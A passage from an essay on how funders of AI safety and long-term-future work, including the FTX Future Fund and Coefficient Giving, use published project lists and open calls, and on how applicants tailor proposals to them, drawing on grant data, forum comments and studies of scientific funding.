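The FTX Future Fund (2022), a large funder of work on humanity's long-term future, tried several of these methods at once. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. At its launch in February 2022, it held an "open call" that combined a wish list with a short-lived open application. It published a longlist of projects and gave people until 21 March to propose one of them, or anything else in its areas of interest. It also ran a one-week competition for additions to the longlist, paying $5,000 for each idea it adopted, and six ideas won.

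Meanwhile, the fund gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets of their own, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, to spend on projects they found. It called these people regrantors, and its staff checked their choices mainly for possible harms. Staff also made grants to projects that they had come across themselves. In June, the FTX Future Fund reported its results so far:

| Source of grants | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants for AI |
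|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call (over 1,700 applications) | 69 | about $26 million | about $380,000 | 15, worth $5 million |
| Fund staff | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million | 1, worth $5 million |

Staff-led grants accounted for by far the most money, but that does not make them the best method. More than half of that money went to Longview Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and a vaccine company. Staff had also expected the best staff-led projects to get most of their funding elsewhere anyway, but thought they would not otherwise have heard of most of the regrantors' projects. A grant that makes a project possible does more good than one of the same size that replaces another funder's money. For AI alone, regrantors made the most grants and gave the most money.

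The totals also leave out the time spent choosing grants. The open call took staff about twice as long as they had hoped, and they thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent. One reader asked whether that figure included the regrantors' time, and noted that applicants to the open call had probably spent more time too. Some of the staff's extra work seems avoidable. First reviewers scored about a fifth of the applications at least six out of ten, and that fifth received roughly 60 of the 69 grants, but staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

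The fund was less than four months old, so it was too early to know what most of the projects would achieve. The report is more useful on who applied. The longlist had strongly influenced a few of the funded projects, including Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of academic experts. The open call also brought in ambitious proposals that the fund would not otherwise have considered, and some applicants from outside its usual circles. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, and his students and collaborators received $1.5 million to work on the theory of AI alignment.

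The fund had hoped for more founders from neighbouring fields, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, but "didn't really get much of that". Most of the applications it liked came from effective altruists or people already working in its areas of interest. One commenter thought three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable idea. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

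The staff-led grants are a poor test of Muehlhauser's method because staff mostly found existing projects and did not recruit people to start new ones. The fund planned to try recruiting founders later in 2022, but FTX collapsed that November.

### Whether ideas, information or founders are scarcest

In *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* (2026), Chen suggested bringing back lists like the Future Fund's now that so much money is entering the field, and offered a new one, with ideas ranging from solid to "completely harebrained". Chen also thought that hiring good people was already the biggest problem for most AI safety organisations, and that more money would make it worse. Chen invited readers who liked the ideas to join an incubator.

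If the main shortage is of good ideas, a funder should take open applications, because its own staff will have thought of only a few of the best projects. If the main shortage is of information, meaning that capable people have suitable plans but do not know who would fund them, a list is the cheapest remedy. If the main shortage is of founders, a longer list will not help much, and the funder has to find founders or make it easier to become one.

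Despite their different methods, EA Funds and Coefficient Giving both think good founders are hard to find. They differ over how to get more of them. EA Funds expects more people to come forward if a first attempt requires less of them, while Muehlhauser thinks that for many critical gaps someone has to go out and persuade them. The Future Fund's experience supports Muehlhauser's view only slightly, because three weeks is a short time to decide on a career change.

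The better approach probably also depends on the project. The students behind MATS had an idea and needed a modest amount of money, which an open application can provide. Protecting AI models from a foreign intelligence service requires specialists, many of whom have never thought of applying for a grant, so calling them is likely to work better than posting on a forum.

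## Whether applicants bend their proposals to fit the list

A list that reaches the right people may still change what they propose. Suppose a funder says it wants an organisation to track AI incidents. One reader has been planning such an organisation for months, learns from the list that somebody would pay for it, and applies. Another drops their own plan and offers to track incidents instead. A third keeps an old plan for a survey of AI users but now describes it as incident tracking.

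Applicants tailor a proposal when they change what they propose, or how they describe it, to match what they think the funder wants. Switching to a listed project and relabelling unchanged work are both tailoring. The reader who had already planned the organisation is not tailoring, because the list affected only whether they applied. Grantmakers may find it hard to tell these applicants apart, since all of them send in a proposal about AI incidents.

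### When switching helps and when it hurts

Switching to a project on the funder's list is not always bad. In an invented example, an applicant's own idea would do 10 units of good and has a 10% chance of funding, while a listed project would do 6 units and has a 30% chance. If neither would go ahead without funding, switching raises the expected good from 1 unit to 1.8.

| Proposal | Value if it goes ahead | Chance of funding | Expected value |
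|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Listed project | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Own idea, if it is really worth 25 | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |

Switching raises the expected value by 0.8, even though the listed project is less valuable. But if the applicant's own idea is worth 25, switching lowers it by 0.7. Switching breaks even when the applicant's own idea is worth 18, three times the value of the listed project, because the listed project is three times as likely to be funded. An applicant who mainly needs funding will compare only the chances of getting it, 30% and 10%, and switch in either case.

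The loss depends on the funder failing to see how good the idea is. If grantmakers could reliably recognise an idea worth 25, its chance of funding would be well above 10%, and if that chance passed 30%, even an applicant who cared only about money would still propose the idea. Applicants also tend to be fond of their own ideas, and some who believe their idea is worth 25 will be wrong because it is worth only 5.

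The calculation changes again when many applicants choose the same listed project. Suppose ten applicants each have a different idea worth 10 units of good and a 10% chance of being funded. Together they can expect to produce 10 units. If all ten switch to the same listed project and the funder needs only one team, they produce at most 6 units, and each applicant's chance falls from 30% to 10%. The funder can pick the best of the ten teams, but that team would have to do the job about two-thirds better than expected to make up the difference. Crowding matters much less for a broad research area, where ten teams can study ten different questions, than for a single project such as a database.

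Relabelling a project to fit the list doesn't change the work, so any harm falls on the funder and other applicants. Everyone gains if the new wording improves the funding chances of an excellent idea that the funder had undervalued. But if it helps a poor idea, that idea may take money from a better project, and the funder may wrongly believe that someone is filling a gap.

### The complaint from applicants

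In December 2024, the EAIF included projects to reduce groupthink in effective altruism on its list of work it wanted to fund. A commenter under Harris's post, who had left the movement angrily a few years before, replied that training people out of groupthink would not work while the funding system rewarded it. Centralised funding, with wide discretion and an unpredictable bar, "gives me no incentive to pursue what I think is best", the commenter wrote. The incentive was to "stick to the popular narrative". The commenter added that people had few places to ask for money, no guarantee of more after the first grant, and no easy way back to a safer career after years in this one.

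This commenter is describing the applicant who has to compare 30% with 10%. A list addresses only part of the complaint. It makes the bar somewhat more predictable, which should help people whose ideas the funder already likes. But it doesn't spread the money among more funders, and when one funder dominates, everyone can learn the popular narrative from its list.

Harris agreed that the post's ideas for improving the community's reasoning would not do much about centralised funding, and asked whether its section on diversifying funders would help. That section included a warning that depending on Open Philanthropy "incentivises deference to OP's views". The commenter thought diversification would help, but perhaps not enough to make effective altruism a good career bet. They were trying to become financially independent of the movement instead.

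In the invented example, a second funder helps only if its preferences differ from the first's. Suppose it decides independently and has the opposite preferences, so the applicant's own idea has a 30% chance and the listed project 10%. Someone who applies to both funders then has a 37% chance of at least one grant with either proposal, and might as well send the better one. If the second funder shares the first one's preferences, the chances are 19% for the applicant's own idea and 51% for the listed project, a wider gap than with one funder. New funders that hire from the same circles and trust the same advisers could therefore increase the total amount of money without making applicants much freer to propose their own ideas.

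Another reader of Harris's post suggested a common application form that many foundations would accept, with a separate version for each cause. The first commenter liked this because applicants would have to be convincing in general "instead of trying to hack the preferences of the specific fund". The reader who proposed it said that most earlier common forms had failed, and thought this was mainly because they covered only one region.

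### Doubts about the funder's judgement

A critic who commented on Mendel's recruitment post was more worried about the people judging the proposals. After three calls with Coefficient Giving, the critic concluded that it could fund the work favoured by people with strong technical models of the hard parts of alignment, but mostly did not. The critic thought this was because most of its grantmakers lacked those models, though some, including Mendel, understood a fair amount.

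If the critic is right, ideas worth 25 really are getting a 10% chance, and a list written by the same grantmakers will draw people away from them. Mendel conceded part of this in the post, writing that if readers wished the team were doing something, there was a good chance the team lacked the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Open Philanthropy had said much the same about the areas marked with a dagger in its 2025 RFP.

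The critic was not neutral either, having sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people they wanted to see making grants. The disagreement is partly about which alignment research is promising, and that question is unsettled. If a funder took the critic's advice, its list would change, and applicants with other views would have a reason to tailor their proposals to the new list.

The critic also observed that most people who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, which makes it hard for either side to talk openly about what the field needs. Tailoring makes this worse, because a funder that receives a hundred proposals echoing its list may conclude that the field agrees with its priorities, when many of the applicants echoed the list only to get a grant.

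### How far invitations to propose something else help

Funders can reply that nobody has to follow the list. Harris told people with a great idea to ignore the list. Coefficient Giving's RFP on forecasting and sound reasoning went further, saying its staff would not be surprised if some of the best sound-reasoning projects they funded were missing from their examples.

These invitations are probably sincere, but unlisted work is still less likely to be funded. Coefficient Giving said in its AI governance RFP that it would consider "exceptional" proposals outside its six subject areas, but that staff expected to be less excited about them. It also said that proposals for anything other than research, training or general support for an organisation would be "less likely to be successful by default". This is useful to know before applying, but it also confirms the lower odds that make people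 switch to listed work. The invitations mostly help applicants who had wrongly assumed they had no chance.

The same RFP said that knowing the broad outlook behind the funder's AI grants would probably improve an applicant's odds, and a footnote suggested some reading. But staff expected many strong applicants to hold views that "differ significantly" from those of most staff working on AI, who also disagreed with one another.

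Both statements can be true. A lawyer who thinks AI catastrophes are unlikely could still understand why the funder worries about them and write a good proposal on who should pay for the damage. But applicants cannot easily tell which disagreements will interest staff and which will make staff doubt the applicant's judgement. A cautious applicant will therefore show familiarity with the funder's outlook and not mention disagreeing with it, which is a mild and probably common form of relabelling.

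In its forecasting RFP, Coefficient Giving tried directly to discourage relabelling. It invited applications from experts in fields such as weather forecasting and supply chains, and told people who did not intend to work on global catastrophic risks that they need not draw a link to them. But it also said that staff would favour projects in line with its priorities, and it counted a clear story about catastrophic risk in a proposal's favour. A weather forecaster could read this as permission to admit that their project had no such link, or as a hint to invent one.

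### When the funder's interests change, or differ from its stated scope

An applicant who switches to a listed project also risks the funder losing interest in it. For example, Coefficient Giving's forecasting RFP closed in February 2026, just before its fund began to wind down. The funder had planned to spend about $8–10 million on proposals received by 6 February, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. It had aimed to reply within six to eight weeks, but the last applicants had waited less than three weeks when they learned that it would fund fewer projects than announced.

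In the invented example, halving the listed project's chance of funding from 30% to 15% cuts its expected value to 0.9, slightly below the 1.0 of the applicant's own idea, so switching is no longer worthwhile. Someone who had wanted to build AI forecasting tools anyway lost a possible grant but still had a project they believed in, while someone who had switched to forecasting for the RFP had a project designed for a fund that was shutting down. Even the successful applicants will probably have to look for other funding when their grants run out.

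Without a list, applicants still try to work out what a funder wants. One applicant publicly questioned whether the LTFF described its scope accurately. The fund's website said that it focused on AI but welcomed proposals on other global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics or nuclear conflict. The applicant looked through the fund's grants and found they were overwhelmingly for AI, with some for biosecurity and community infrastructure. The applicant could not find a recent grant for any other catastrophic risk, although they and several people they knew had applied for one.

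The fund replied that it considered other areas but rarely funded anything outside AI and biosecurity, apart from occasional work on forecasting, broad strategy and building the field. The applicant asked it to say on its website that it would not fund work on other catastrophic risks, to save everyone the effort. The fund was reluctant to rule such work out because it still funded a small amount outside those two areas. The applicant explained that they meant subjects such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons and climate change, where they saw no reason to expect any grants.

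Both sides had a point, but applicants who believed the stated scope lost the most, because they spent time on proposals with very little chance. Applicants still have an incentive to tailor their proposals when the scope is broad, but they have to infer the funder's preferences from its past grants, which is easier for people who already know the fund. A published list at least gives newcomers the same information as those people.

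### What studies of scientists have found

Economists and sociologists have studied how funding affects what academic scientists work on. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, to examine who responds when the NIH invites proposals on a set topic. These invitations are much like RFPs in AI safety.

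Myers found that scientists are reluctant to change research direction. The abstract of a working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that persuading a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, a fairly small change, takes four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the money on offer. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

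So most scientists who respond to a call probably already work close to its topic. This suggests that lists mainly attract people who already have suitable projects, and that fewer applicants switch topics than the critics fear. In the 2018 abstract, directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. The published version was more favourable to directed research, because the scientists who pursued the targeted grants seemed more productive, which might more than cover the extra cost.

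I would expect AI safety applicants to switch more readily than this, and there are fairly plain reasons for it.

An NIH scientist usually has a laboratory, a salary, specialised equipment and years of training to protect. Many people who apply to AI safety funders are early in their careers and live from one short grant to the next, so they have less to give up and need the money more. Myers's method also cannot detect relabelling. It cannot distinguish a scientist who gives an old project a new title from one who has learned that the old project is wanted, because both respond to a call close to their earlier work.

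Switching can also make the work worse. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) assesses research which found that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their earlier work. The evaluator praised the data but thought the research paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also thought the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the pattern. If the penalty is real, the listed project in the invented example is worth less to someone new to the subject. If it is worth 3 units instead of 6, its expected value is 0.9 and the applicant should keep their own idea. The penalty matters less for a student with no established line of work.

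Interview studies are better evidence of whether applicants change their proposals. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities and found that they adapted their research to the funding available, which affected its quality and innovativeness. Their strategies differed between the two countries, and between top scientists and the rest. Laudel thought the findings would apply to other expensive fields that had moved from regular university funding to outside grants. AI safety research outside companies also relies heavily on grants, though much of it costs far less than experimental physics.

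*How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 41 health researchers who had won grants from New Zealand's Health Research Council, six of whom had also sat on its review committees. The interviewees tried to show that their projects were feasible, matched the funder's mission and had a strong team. Some saw the council as a customer whose agenda they had to meet, and talked about making world-class research fit its criteria.

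Some applicants overdid the tailoring by asking easier questions, cutting the most innovative parts of a proposal, or doing half the work before they applied. Much of this tailoring made projects less risky and had little to do with their subject. An AI safety funder could therefore publish an excellent list of subjects and still get timid proposals if applicants believed it penalized risky projects. The study covers only people who won grants, so it cannot show whether applicants who tailored less were more likely to be rejected.

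Some life scientists apply for grants with their "boring" ideas and set aside part of the money for experimental ones, according to a 2019 investigation by Alexey Guzey that Asparouhova cites in writing about science funding. In such cases, a funder that judged its list by the applications it received would overestimate how much the list had changed researchers' work.

The founders of Fast Grants, a programme of quick funding for COVID-19 research, reported on a survey of its recipients in the online publication Future. Of the scientists who responded, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. The founders also reported that 81% would become more ambitious, 62% would work outside their usual field, and 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

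These answers suggest that funding constrains even very successful scientists. They are weaker evidence about lists, because respondents were imagining money with no restrictions at all, including slow reviews and spending rules. People may also overestimate how bold they would be. The founders ran the survey while arguing for alternatives to the NIH's way of funding science.

None of these studies looked at AI safety applicants, but Fast Grants offers one way to limit switching. It accepted only scientists who had their own laboratories or research programmes and were already working on COVID-19, the one subject it funded. It still received 4,000 serious applications within a week, and 64% of the recipients surveyed said their project would not have happened without the grant. An AI safety funder could copy this rule and accept only people already working on the listed problem, but it would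 turn away the newcomers that many of these lists are meant to attract.
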